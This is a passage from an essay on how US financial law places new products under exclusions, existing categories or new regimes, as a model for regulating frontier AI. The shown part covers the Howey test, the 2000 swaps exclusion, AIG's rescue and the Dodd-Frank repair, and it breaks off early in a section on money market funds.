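# Exclusions, existing categories and new categories: what financial regulation suggests for frontier AI

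## How the law places a new financial product

In the United States, a company's duties under financial law depend on which legal definition its product fits. Congress and the state legislatures have written separate bodies of law for securities, futures contracts, insurance and bank deposits. A company that offers a security to the public must register the offering and disclose facts about its business. A company that wants to take federally insured deposits must first get a charter as a bank, savings association or credit union. Many of the definitions date from the 1930s or earlier, but financial firms keep inventing products that legislators did not have in mind.

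Lawmakers can exclude a new financial product from the law, fit it into an existing category, or write a new category for it. They have the same three options for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms that develop them. Finance offers a long record of what followed from each option.

### Who regulates what

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities sold to the public, such as stocks and bonds, along with the exchanges, brokers and investment funds that deal in them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and most other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises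 national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state banks that have joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures deposits and supervises the remaining state banks. State insurance departments license and supervise insurers, and federal agencies play a secondary role. State gambling regulators license casinos and bookmakers. They matter to finance because a contract that pays out on an uncertain event can be hard to tell from a bet.

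These boundaries follow legal form more than economic substance. Jurisdiction usually depends on a firm's type of charter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), so two firms doing much the same thing can have different regulators and rules. *Who Regulates Whom* (Labonte 2023) gives the example of "shadow banking", which is lending and deposit-taking in the securities markets that is economically close to what banks do but falls outside the formal definition of banking. Firms can therefore benefit from regulatory arbitrage, which means structuring a product to fall under the lightest available rules without changing what it does.

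So a new product may fall under one regulator, or two, or none. When Bitcoin's price rose nearly twentyfold in 2017, regulators had to ask whether it was a currency, a security, a commodity or something that needed its own category, as the law professors Yadav and Brummer recount in *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma* (2019). The argument continued long after the boom. In 2026, after a bill in Congress stalled, the CFTC was still seeking authority over direct trading in crypto tokens through a creative use of an existing statute, according to Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight*.

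### Three choices

An exclusion, or carve-out, puts a product outside a body of law that would or might otherwise cover it. Its effect depends on whether another agency, or second supervisor, still has authority over the product. If one does, the exclusion mostly shifts responsibility for the product to that agency. If none does, the product has no supervisor. Congress can also displace state law at the same time, which lawyers call preemption, with or without a federal rule to replace it.

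Placing a new product in an existing category is the easiest option, since it often needs no new statute. An agency or a court decides that an old definition already covers the product. The drawback is that all of that category's duties then apply, including those designed for a quite different product.

A new category, which lawyers call a *sui generis* regime, has its own definition and duties, written for one kind of product or firm. It can fit far better than an existing category, but creating it usually takes legislation, which is slow. It also needs a trigger, a test such as a definition or a size limit that decides whether the regime applies. Firms can then structure themselves or their products to avoid meeting that test.

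### The Howey test

"Security" is the most flexible of the existing categories. The Securities Act of 1933 lists familiar instruments such as stocks, bonds and notes, along with looser terms such as "investment contract", which Congress left undefined. The working definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946).

The Howey company planted about 500 acres of Florida citrus trees a year, kept half of them and sold the other half in narrow strips. Many of the buyers were guests at a resort hotel the company owned nearby, and few knew anything about growing fruit. Of the 42 buyers in the period before the court, 31 bought less than five acres each, with an average of 1.33 acres. Each buyer received a deed to the land. Most also signed a contract, generally for ten years, under which a sister company tended the trees, pooled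 everyone's fruit, sold it and paid them a share of the net profit. The buyers had no right to any particular fruit.

Two lower courts treated the arrangement as an ordinary sale of land with a management agreement attached. The Supreme Court looked at it as a whole and concluded that people were putting money into a citrus business that somebody else ran, and that the deeds were incidental. Its test has four parts, though some courts join the last two and count three. To illustrate the test, suppose Dana asks twenty neighbors for $500 each, buys a food truck, runs it, and promises to split the profits with them.

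1. *An investment of money.* The neighbors hand over cash and put it at risk.
2. *A common enterprise.* All the money goes into one truck, and the neighbors do well or badly together. Judges differ over how much togetherness this takes, a disagreement that gives *Why the Common Enterprise Test Lacks a Common Definition* its title.
3. *An expectation of profit.* Dana has promised a share of the profits. If she had sold the neighbors $500 books of lunch vouchers instead, they would have bought lunch, and the securities laws generally do not reach things that people buy to use or consume.
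4. *Profit from the efforts of others.* Dana drives, cooks and sets the menu. If all twenty neighbors ran the truck together, this part would fail.

The 1946 opinion required the profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts loosened that requirement. According to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), the question is now whether other people do the essential managerial work, meaning the work that decides whether the business succeeds. Clerical and administrative help does not count. In the same document, the SEC dropped its earlier suggestions that the second part of the test was not required.

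Dana meets all four parts, so she has offered securities and should have registered them unless an exemption applies. Her good intentions make no difference, because the Court held that an honest mistake about the law does not excuse a failure to register.

The justices wanted a principle that could adapt to schemes nobody had thought of yet, and courts have applied it to new products for eighty years without help from Congress. But a seller with an unusual product often cannot be sure how the law will treat it until a judge decides. Justice Frankfurter saw part of this problem in his dissent. Quoting the trial judge, he pointed out that nine of the 51 buyers never took the service contract, and he found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress meant to catch every innocent transaction because someone else might abuse the same form.

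### Tools between the choices

Agencies can adjust these choices without a new statute. One way is a conditional exemption, which frees a firm from some of the rules, usually in exchange for promises, but keeps it inside the regime. The SEC proposed this approach in August 2026 for some offerings of crypto tokens, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions*. An exemption can seem identical to an exclusion at first, but if something goes wrong, the agency that granted the exemption still has authority over the product and can tighten the conditions.

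In an interpretation, an agency announces how it reads an existing term. The SEC and CFTC document is an interpretation that sorts crypto assets into five kinds and explains which of them the SEC regards as securities. It replaced guidance that SEC staff had published in 2019. An agency can issue an interpretation quickly, and later commissioners can rewrite it just as quickly. An interpretation cannot change the Howey test, which binds the agency.

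Enforcement is the bluntest of the tools. The agency sues one seller, and other sellers learn the rule from the judgment. Howey began with such a suit. The rule comes after people have bought the product, which is one reason critics of the SEC's crypto lawsuits complained of "regulation by enforcement."

Other scholars sort regulators' responses differently. Yadav and Brummer describe a spectrum that runs from informal guidance through pilot programs and special licenses to "sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes some rules while firms test a product. Omarova's *Dealing with Disruption* (2020) has three groups, which are experimentation (the sandboxes), incorporation (special charters and licenses for newcomers) and accommodation (a looser adjustment of regulators' own practices to new technology). Omarova leaves out whether a product counts as a security or a commodity, as too detailed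 for that purpose, but observes that such definitional questions are the key to extending a regulator's jurisdiction. A history of particular products should therefore start with them.

### When to act, and what to give up

Any argument about where the law should place a financial product involves a dispute over whether the product is new. Many commentators think financial technology is "more of the same", in which case regulators can apply the rules they have. Ofir and Sadeh (2021) partly agree in *More of the Same or Real Transformation*. They argue that the new applications mostly worsen familiar problems when considered individually, but that together they change who is in the industry and how fast it moves, which does call for new rules. Regulators find the speed hardest to handle. The crypto market grew from nothing in 2008 to about $800 billion by January 2018, a short period for a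 regulatory agency.

*Timing the Regulatory Tightrope* (Robertson 2023) offers a theory of the speed problem. When a product first appears, regulators know little about its risks or benefits. The market is also small, so even a good rule would not achieve much, and a bad one could do damage. It therefore makes sense to wait. But while regulators learn, the product gains customers, firms and investors who will fight to keep it as it is, and eventually they can block a rule that would be good for everyone else. Waiting lowers the chance of a mistake but also leaves regulators with fewer options. In this context, "entrenchment" means the loss of those options as a market and its defenders grow.

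In a shorter essay, *For Regulators, It's All About Timing*, Robertson doubts that it is enough to let firms experiment only inside the regulatory system, where an agency can watch them. Crypto tokens grew up in a legal gray area and money market funds (mutual funds that people use like bank accounts) grew up under an SEC rule, yet both became hard to regulate. Plain exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) also relied on SEC exemptions but seem to have done little harm. Robertson concludes that no simple rule shows when it is too late for regulators to act.

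If nobody can identify the moment in advance, the theory explains a failure to regulate better than it predicts one. It also does not address whether the constituency might be right, since a large market sometimes has many defenders because the product is good. Mistakes from regulating too early may last even longer than mistakes from regulating too late, and attract less attention, because a product killed by an early rule leaves nobody to lobby for the rule's repeal.

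Yadav and Brummer are concerned with what regulators must give up, whenever they act. They start from three goals. One is clear rules, which people can understand, anticipate and apply. Another is market integrity, which covers protection from fraud and also the stability of firms and markets. The last is financial innovation. Their hypothesis is that regulators can secure at most two of these at any given time, and they work through the pairs:

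- Clear rules and market integrity together require broad prohibitions, which stifle innovation.
- Clear rules and innovation together produce simple, light regulation, and consumers and markets carry more risk.
- Innovation and market integrity together require a tangle of rules and exemptions. Compliance becomes expensive, and small firms suffer most.

They read American history as moving between these extremes. The New Deal laws of the 1930s curbed banks and speculation after the crash of 1929. Deregulation in the 1990s and early 2000s dismantled important parts of those laws. The Dodd-Frank Act, a vast and complicated statute, followed the crisis of 2008.

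The trilemma maps fairly well onto the choice of category. An exclusion is clear and friendly to innovation but gives up market integrity unless a second supervisor steps in. A flexible old category such as "investment contract" protects buyers but leaves sellers unsure whether it covers them. A new category tries to meet all three goals at once, so if Yadav and Brummer are right, it should end up either complicated or restrictive. Plain exchange-traded funds cast doubt on that prediction. They now have a single SEC rule, a huge market and a good record, which looks a lot like meeting all three goals. But getting there took more than 25 years of individual exemption letters, and the trilemma applies only "at any given time", which leaves room for a regulator to meet the third goal later.

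If both theories are right, an exclusion will be the hardest choice for lawmakers to undo. A light, clear rule is the most likely to make a market grow quickly, and on Robertson's account a market that has grown quickly is the hardest to bring back under supervision.

### How to judge the outcome

The financial cases can be compared on four measures. The most important is harm, meaning losses, runs, frauds and emergency rescues. Markets can crash under any legal category, so harm counts against a placement only if a different one would have imposed a duty, such as disclosure or a capital requirement, that would plausibly have reduced the harm. The next is whether the market grew or failed. A badly chosen category can drive a useful product off the market, but growth alone is weak evidence of a good choice, since a product may be growing because nobody supervises it.

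It also matters who lost money. Professional investors who understood the risk, retirees who thought they had a savings account and taxpayers who never bought the product are in different positions. The last factor is how many years passed between the original decision and the statute or rule that repaired it. Only changes that respond to the harm should count as repairs, because legislators also rewrite financial law for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes.

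The well-known cases are a biased sample. Labonte notes that Congress and the agencies usually add authority after failures and trim it during booms; Congress created the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in response to the Great Depression, and passed Dodd-Frank in response to the crisis of 2007–2009. Disasters therefore produce hearings, reports and statutes, while an exclusion that caused no trouble is barely documented. The well-known cases can show how a choice goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Overly heavy regulation is even harder to see, because a product it kept off the market has no customers or losses to study, and nobody can count such products.

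## Swaps: excluded in 2000, brought back in 2010

Swaps are the best-documented exclusion in American financial law. They are contracts that banks and other large institutions mostly make "over the counter", meaning directly with each other and not on an exchange. Congress took most swaps out of federal regulation in December 2000. In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly collapsed, largely because of swaps it had sold, and the government committed more than $180 billion to support it. Congress put swaps back under regulation in July 2010, using two new legal categories, but dealers in one of those categories did not have to register until more than eleven years later.

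### How two common swaps work

In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange one kind of interest payment for another. Suppose a furniture company has borrowed $10 million at a floating rate and worries that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank 5 percent a year on $10 million, while the bank pays it the floating rate on the same sum. If the floating rate goes to 7 percent, the bank owes $700,000 for the year and the company owes $500,000, so the bank sends the difference, $200,000. The company owes $700,000 in interest on its loan, and the bank's payment reduces its total cost to $500,000. If the floating rate falls to 3 percent, the company sends the bank $200,000 and again pays $500,000 in all.

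Traders call the $10 million the notional amount. Neither side hands it over, and it is a poor measure of how much anyone could lose. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, put the market value of such contracts at about 3 percent of their notional amount. Figures in the hundreds of trillions are usually notional amounts too, so they far exceed the contracts' market value.

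A credit default swap transfers the risk that a borrower will fail to pay. Suppose an investor owns $10 million of an airline's bonds and pays a bank 1 percent a year, or $100,000, to cover the loss if the airline defaults. If the airline goes bankrupt and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the bank pays $6 million. This looks like insurance, except that the buyer does not have to own the bonds. Someone who thinks the airline will fail can buy the same swap and collect the same $6 million if it does.

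The seller can owe money long before any default. Suppose that after one year of a five-year swap the airline looks more likely to default, and new buyers have to pay 5 percent a year for the same protection. The first buyer pays $400,000 a year less than they do, a saving worth about $1.6 million over the remaining four years, or a little less after discounting. Many contracts require the seller to hand over cash as collateral when this value grows, and some require more if a rating agency downgrades the seller. A seller can therefore run out of cash even if the airline never defaults.

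### Were swaps illegal futures?

Since 1974 the Commodity Exchange Act had given the CFTC exclusive authority over futures, and with few exceptions a futures contract was legal only on an exchange that the CFTC had approved. The swap market developed outside these exchanges in the 1980s. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, a summary for Congress, thought that a plain reading of the old law covered swaps, since they serve the same purposes as futures and can often replace them. The CFTC did not insist on this reading. But anyone losing money on a swap had a reason to ask a court to adopt it, and such a ruling could have voided trillions of dollars of contracts.

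In 1989 the CFTC said in a policy statement that it would not regulate swaps that met certain conditions. The parties had to tailor the terms individually, enter the swap as part of their line of business and not market it to the public. In 1992 Congress gave the agency power to exempt transactions without first deciding whether they were futures. The agency used that power to exempt swaps in January 1993, on condition that the parties were institutions or wealthy individuals, the contracts were not standardized, each side's creditworthiness mattered to the deal, and nobody traded the contracts on an exchange-like facility.

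These conditions perversely discouraged firms from using a clearinghouse, which stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract, collects collateral from both, and pays if one of them fails. Neither the policy statement nor the 1993 exemption covered swaps that went through one, so firms that wanted to stay safely outside futures law had to bear the risk of each other's default.

The 1993 exemption also left swaps tied to a single company's bonds at legal risk. In the early 1980s Congress had banned futures on individual corporate securities, and the CFTC had no power to make exceptions to that ban. If a court decided that such a swap was a future, the exemption could not protect it. Dealers in credit swaps had to rely on the older policy statement, which was only an agency's view of what it ought to regulate. Interest-rate swaps, by far the larger market, had firmer legal protection.

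### Born's concept release

Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, reopened the matter in May 1998 with a concept release, a request for comments that an agency issues before it proposes any rule. The release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), described how the market had changed since 1993. Outstanding interest-rate and currency contracts had reached $28.7 trillion, up 154 percent in two and a half years. Some products were becoming standardized, less sophisticated customers were entering the market, and the General Accounting Office had counted 360 substantial losses among users. The agency asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades, and whether an industry body could do some of this work. It said that it had "no preconceived result in mind", that existing exemptions remained in force, and that any new restrictions would apply only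 to future contracts.

On the day the CFTC issued the release, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC announced that they had "grave concerns" and were ready to seek legislation. Their worry had some basis. By asking whether it should regulate swaps under futures law, the CFTC implied that swaps might be futures, and off-exchange futures might be void. Opponents also argued that regulation could drive an $80 trillion business overseas, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*.

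In testimony to a House committee in July, Born (1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*) warned that a pending bill would stop the CFTC from acting in a swap market emergency. Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions, nearly failed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. That fall, Congress nonetheless limited the CFTC's power to write rules on swaps until March 30, 1999. Born left the agency in 1999.

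### The Working Group's recommendation

Congress had also asked for a study from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consists of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. In the resulting report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), all four agencies, including the CFTC under its new chairman, William Rainer, recommended excluding most financial swaps from the Act. They had quarrelled over derivatives for years, and Jickling thought their unanimity remarkable.

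They argued that large institutions did not need the protections that the law gives small customers, and that interest-rate swaps are hard to manipulate because they pay out on rates set in huge, liquid markets. They also argued that legal uncertainty was itself a danger and was holding back clearinghouses that could make the market safer. They therefore wanted Congress to allow swaps to be cleared and to require supervision of any clearinghouse that cleared them. They found "no compelling evidence of problems" in privately negotiated swaps that would justify regulating them under the Act.

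They also argued that federal agencies already watched most dealers, directly or indirectly, because most dealers were banks, securities firms or their affiliates. A small number of the others belonged to insurance, finance and energy companies. AIG's swap business was one such dealer. These dealers had a small share of the market, the top 25 dealers worldwide were all banks, securities firms or their affiliates, and the other parties to these dealers' contracts seemed to be keeping their risks in check. The Working Group recommended continued monitoring of these dealers but no legislation.

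The four officials based this judgment on figures that were accurate in 1999. At the end of 1998, 72 percent of over-the-counter derivatives were interest-rate contracts, 26 percent were foreign-exchange contracts and about 2 percent were tied to shares. Credit default swaps were too small to be listed separately. Congress based a permanent rule on this description of the market.

### What the 2000 Act excluded

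The House passed a version of the legislation in October 2000, but the Senate never voted on its own bill. After negotiations, sponsors introduced a new text on December 14, and six days later Congress folded it into a large spending bill, which became law on December 21. The *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000) also allowed trading in single-stock futures, which Congress had previously banned.

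Whether a swap was excluded depended on who the parties were, what the contract was about and how they traded it. The parties had to be "eligible contract participants", which included banks, state-regulated insurers, brokers, most governments, companies with more than $10 million in assets, and companies worth more than $1 million that were managing a business risk. An individual needed more than $10 million in assets, or more than $5 million if they were using the swap to manage a risk. The Working Group had suggested considering a stricter test that would shut out people with less than $25 million to invest.

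The Act then sorted the subject matter:

- "Excluded commodities" were financial: interest rates, currencies, securities, credit risk, inflation, and events beyond the parties' control that have an economic consequence. If eligible parties traded these off an exchange, almost nothing in the Commodity Exchange Act applied.
- "Exempt commodities" were everything else except farm products, which in practice meant energy and metals. Some rules against fraud and manipulation still applied to these.
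- Agricultural contracts stayed on CFTC-regulated exchanges.

A further clause of the Commodity Exchange Act, as reproduced by Justia, excluded any swap on a non-agricultural commodity if eligible parties had negotiated it individually off an exchange. Energy and metal swaps could therefore be completely excluded too. The Working Group had advised against excluding swaps on commodities with finite supplies, which traders can corner, so Congress excluded more than the Working Group had asked for.

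Congress also limited the SEC's authority over swaps. It declared that swaps between eligible parties were not securities and forbade the SEC to require their registration. Where a swap was based on a security, the SEC could still sue over fraud, manipulation or insider trading, but it could not require reports or records as a precaution, even though these might have revealed such misconduct.

State law remained an obstacle because many states had laws against gambling and against bucket shops, which took bets on prices from customers without buying or selling anything on a market. A swap between two parties who own nothing related to it can look much like such a bet. Congress overrode these state laws for excluded swaps, leaving only general laws against fraud. The override for bank swaps, in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2004),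 covers any state or local law that "prohibits or regulates gaming". Congress also kept swaps between eligible parties enforceable even if they failed to meet the conditions for exclusion.

The exclusion therefore preempted state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Under the 1993 exemption, the CFTC had kept its powers over fraud and manipulation and could have tightened the exemption's conditions. After 2000, only Congress could tighten the rules.

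Insurance law might still have applied to credit default swaps. In June 2000 the New York State Insurance Department's lawyers concluded that a swap is not an insurance contract if it pays the buyer whether or not the buyer has suffered a loss, because insurance compensates for a loss. They had not been asked about swaps that protect buyers against losses on bonds they own, which are much closer to insurance, but the department did not try to regulate those swaps either until after AIG's rescue.

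### AIG's swap book

The notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Credit default swaps, negligible in the 1990s, had grown to about $57 trillion by mid-2008.

AIG sold them through a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products, which had its main offices in Connecticut and London. By the end of 2007 it had promised protection on about $527 billion of debt. About $379 billion of this covered loans and other assets held by European banks, which bought the swaps so that they could hold less capital. The dangerous part was the roughly $78 billion that covered collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of bonds cut into slices that take losses in order. Many of the bonds were backed by subprime mortgages. The swaps covered the safest slices, which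 would lose money only after all the others had been wiped out. In August 2007 the subsidiary's head told investors that he could not foresee losing a dollar on them.

AIG could get into trouble without a default, because its swaps on these bundles generally required it to post collateral if the bundles' market value fell or a rating agency downgraded AIG. Goldman Sachs made the first large demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007. Several senior AIG executives later told investigators that they had not known about the collateral terms until the demands began. By mid-September 2008 AIG had posted about $19 billion in collateral. On September 15, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the rating agencies downgraded AIG, and its swap buyers became entitled to roughly $13 billion more.

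The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion the next day, and the government took a stake of almost 80 percent. The total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion. In late 2008 a vehicle financed mainly by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought bundles with a face value of about $62 billion from the banks that held AIG's protection. The purchase price and the collateral the banks already had added up to the full face value, so the banks lost nothing. The government later sold its holdings and reported an overall gain of about $23 billion, but the public had carried the risk without being paid for it in advance.

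### Who could have seen it

The swaps were spread across the jurisdictions of several agencies, and each had a reason not to add them up.

- The CFTC had no authority over individually negotiated swaps between eligible parties, and it received no reports of them.
- The SEC reviewed AIG's accounts, as it does for any listed company, and these disclosed the overall size of the swap book. It could not require trade reports or capital for the swaps.
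- State insurance departments supervised AIG's insurance companies. Financial Products was a separate subsidiary that did not sell insurance in the legal sense.
- Bank supervisors saw the other side. For a bank, buying protection from a highly rated seller reduced risk, so supervisors let it hold less capital. They were not responsible for the seller.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that Congress has since abolished, did have authority over AIG Financial Products, a global derivatives dealer. It supervised the whole AIG group because AIG owned a small savings bank, and it could examine Financial Products and object to what it found. But its expertise was in mortgage lenders, and one of its senior officials conceded after the rescue that it had not recognized the danger in time.

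### Did the 2000 Act cause the crisis?

The law professor Lynn Stout makes the strongest claim. Her *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011) traces the crisis "first and foremost" to the 2000 Act. She argues that English and American judges had long refused to enforce "difference contracts", bets on prices that hedged nothing. Speculators therefore moved to exchanges, whose clearinghouses guaranteed payment and contained the risk, and the Commodity Exchange Act later kept them there. In her account, the 2000 Act made speculative off-exchange derivatives legal for the first time in American history, and the market and its risks then grew rapidly.

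The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel Congress created to investigate the crisis, reached a milder version of this view in January 2011. Its six-member majority called the 2000 legislation a key turning point on the way to the crisis. They argued that credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy mortgage securities and let people make many bets on the same bad mortgages, and that fear about who owed what to whom made the panic worse. Some of the policy's supporters later agreed. In *Unregulated Derivatives Trading Fueled the Lending Frenzy*, a chapter for the campaign group Public Citizen, Lincoln (2012) quotes former President Clinton, who signed the Act, conceding in 2010 that he had been wrong to expect little harm because so few investors were involved.

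The four other commissioners dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, pointed to a worldwide credit bubble, bad mortgages and thinly capitalized firms that had all bet on housing. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy for encouraging millions of weak mortgages, and regarded AIG as an outlier. A policy analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that markets absorbed the liquidation of Lehman's derivatives without disruption, and that losses on swap-based mortgage bundles were small compared with losses on mortgages and ordinary mortgage securities. *Derivatives Are Not To Blame*, an opinion piece in GlobalCapital, does not fully absolve the industry but emphasizes the role of investment banks that financed long-term assets with overnight loans.

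I think the dissenters and their allies have the better case on the crisis as a whole, because most of the losses came from housing, and Lehman would have been exposed to a run on its funding whether or not its swaps were regulated.

Stout also calls the removal of the old restraints "sudden and wholesale", but in her own account lawmakers and regulators dismantled them through the 1980s and 1990s. That gradual timing fits the record of 1989 and 1993 much better. Jickling describes the 2000 Act as codifying the unregulated status that some derivatives already had. The growth figures give little support to the idea that the Act started the boom. The contracts in the CFTC's 1998 release had been growing by about 45 percent a year before the Act, while the wider market grew by about 30 percent a year after it. The two series cover different products, so the comparison is rough.

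AIG is a harder case. Defenders of the Act say that AIG's swaps would have been allowed without it, and on a first reading they are right. AIG negotiated the swaps privately with large institutions, so they met the main conditions of the 1993 exemption. Even Stout's old common-law rule might have allowed most of them, because it permitted hedging contracts and the European banks were hedging assets they owned.

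But many of AIG's worst swaps were tied to securities, where the 1993 exemption had a gap. Without the Act, dealers would have been selling these swaps under the 1989 policy statement, with some legal doubt. That might have kept the market smaller, and it might also have led Congress to pass a narrower fix. The CFTC would have kept the power to demand reports or capital, although nothing suggests that it would have used that power before 2007. Its own chairman had endorsed the exclusion, and the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had opposed even asking the question.

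AIG also lost heavily in a part of its business that state regulators did supervise. Its life insurers had lent out securities, taken cash in return and invested much of the cash in mortgage bonds. When the borrowers wanted their cash back, AIG could not sell the bonds for enough to repay them. AIG disclosed in March 2009 that about $44 billion of the government's support had gone to these borrowers by the end of 2008, compared with about $22 billion in collateral for swap buyers and $27 billion to buy out their contracts. Swaps took more of the support, but securities lending took enough that AIG might have been in danger even without the swaps.

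Bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac, which guaranteed similar mortgage bundles under state insurance law, are a partial test of what insurance regulation would have done. They misjudged the risk as badly as AIG did, and Ambac went bankrupt in 2010. But their guarantees generally paid only when a bond missed a payment, and did not require them to post cash when prices fell. The insurers declined over years and needed no federal rescue. Regulating AIG's swaps as insurance would probably not have stopped the company from making a bad bet, but reserves and a ban on collateral calls could have made its failure slower and cheaper for the public.

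If the test is whether putting swaps in another legal category would have imposed a useful duty, the exclusion is partly to blame for what happened at AIG but not for the crisis as a whole. A requirement to post collateral from the first day, or to hold capital against $78 billion of mortgage risk, would have made AIG's swap business much less attractive. Congress had left no regulator except the thrift office able to impose such a requirement.

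### The repair

New York moved first. In September 2008 its insurance superintendent announced that, from January 2009, the state would treat a swap as insurance when the buyer owned the debt it covered. The state suspended the plan in November, as federal officials prepared a national approach.

Stout's *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (2009) proposed going back further, to the old rule under which courts declined to enforce purely speculative contracts. This would need no agency, but it would bring back the uncertainty that had caused concern in the 1990s, since a judge would have to decide after the fact whether each contract was a hedge.

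The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on July 21, 2010, created two new categories, the "swap", regulated by the CFTC, and the "security-based swap", regulated by the SEC. The first covers contracts on interest rates, currencies, commodities or a broad index. The second covers contracts on a single company's shares or debt, or on a narrow group of securities. A credit default swap on one airline therefore has a different regulator from one on an index of 125 companies, although the same trader may sell both. Bank regulators set capital and collateral requirements for dealers that are banks. Congress also declared that swaps are not insurance and barred states from regulating them as insurance, while supplying the federal rules that had been missing in 2000.

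Congress took much of its 2010 definition of a swap from the 2000 exclusion. The exclusion had described a swap as, among other things, a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Those words excluded contracts from regulation, so their breadth did not harm the industry. In 2010 Congress used the same words to bring contracts under regulation, which is why exchanges can now claim that bets on sports results are swaps.

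Putting the categories into practice took much longer than writing them.

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | Joint CFTC and SEC rules defining the two categories |
| End of 2012 | First swap dealers register with the CFTC and report trades |
| March 2013 | CFTC requires clearing of common interest-rate and credit index swaps |
| February 2014 | CFTC requires trading of some swaps on regulated platforms |
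| September 2016 | Collateral rules for uncleared swaps begin, with the last phase in 2022 |
| November 2021 | Security-based swap dealers register with the SEC and report trades |

Clearing is the most obvious success of the 2010 reform. The 2000 Act had permitted it, but Jickling found two years later that clearinghouses had not significantly displaced the old dealer market. After the CFTC made clearing compulsory, clearinghouses came to handle about three quarters of interest-rate derivatives by notional amount, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Their share of credit default swaps rose from 17 percent in mid-2011 to more than half by 2018. The total amount of credit default swaps fell from about $57 trillion in mid-2008 to around $10 trillion or less, partly because dealers cancelled offsetting contracts and partly because demand fell. But clearing concentrates risk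 in the clearinghouse, as the Working Group noted in 1999, and a clearinghouse's failure would now be a disaster.

Swap reporting started badly. In 2013 the CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia admitted that the agency could not find JPMorgan's "London Whale" trades, which had cost the bank more than $6 billion the year before, in its new data. The agency later rewrote its reporting rules, and the main changes took effect in December 2022. The law professor Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, still counts the reporting duties as a success because they made the market more transparent, and the CFTC can at least now obtain a record of who holds which swaps.

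In March 2021, almost eleven years after Congress had told the SEC to collect reports on security-based swaps, its reporting rules were still eight months from taking effect. That month Archegos Capital Management, a private firm that invested one family's money, defaulted on swaps of this kind, which gave it the gains and losses on a handful of companies' shares. It had made similar bets through several banks, and none of them knew how large the total was. The banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse. Reports would have given the SEC a way to add up the positions, though they would not have shown one bank what Archegos owed another, since the public data do not name customers.

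## Money market funds and exchange-traded funds: admitted by exemption

Unlike the swaps exclusion, an exemption lets the agency tighten the rules later. The Investment Company Act of 1940, which governs mutual funds, allows the SEC to exempt a fund from parts of the Act if this serves the public interest and protects investors, and the agency can attach conditions. The SEC used this power to admit money market funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which the Act would otherwise have forbidden. Money market funds needed federal rescues in 2008 and 2020, while ETFs grew even larger with far less trouble.

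### Interest caps and the one-dollar share

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy securities and must buy back its shares on demand at their current value. The fund normally has to calculate that value from market prices every business day. If its securities fall 1 percent, a $10 share falls to $9.90.

Money market funds hold short-term debt, such as Treasury bills and commercial paper, which companies issue to borrow for a few days or months. The funds owed their early success to Regulation Q, under which the Federal Reserve capped the interest banks could pay on savings accounts and banned interest on checking accounts. The cap on ordinary savings accounts never rose above 5.5 percent, while Treasury bills paid more than 10 percent from late 1979 through 1982. Small savers could not easily switch, because the smallest Treasury bill cost $10,000 and commercial paper started at $25,000,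 according to *History of Rule 2a-7* (2012) from the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade association. The first money market fund opened in 1971 and let small savers buy shares in a large portfolio. By the end of 1974 these funds held $2.4 billion, about 7 percent of the fund industry's assets, up from 0.2 percent a year earlier.

Savers wanted something like a deposit, where they could put in a dollar and get back a dollar plus interest. Funds found two ways to provide it:

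- *Penny rounding.* The fund sets its share price at $1.00 and rounds to the nearest cent. The price of a $10 share changes once the portfolio moves by 0.05 percent, but a $1 share stays put until the portfolio moves by 0.5 percent.
- *Amortized cost.* The fund ignores market prices. If it pays $990 for a note that will pay $1,000 in 100 days, it values the note at $990 and adds ten cents a day. If interest rates jump and the note would now sell for only $985, the fund's books do not change.

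Either way, the fund pays out each day's income as a dividend, so the share price does not creep above $1.00.

### From individual orders to Rule 2a-7

In 1975, when only 36 money market funds had registered, the SEC proposed to stop them from using amortized cost. SEC staff (1977) warned in a memo that such valuation practices could "distort or dilute" investors' returns. When an investor redeems a share for more than it is worth, the remaining investors bear the loss. In May 1977 the agency issued an interpretation that barred amortized cost for debt with more than 60 days to run and required pricing too precise to allow penny rounding.

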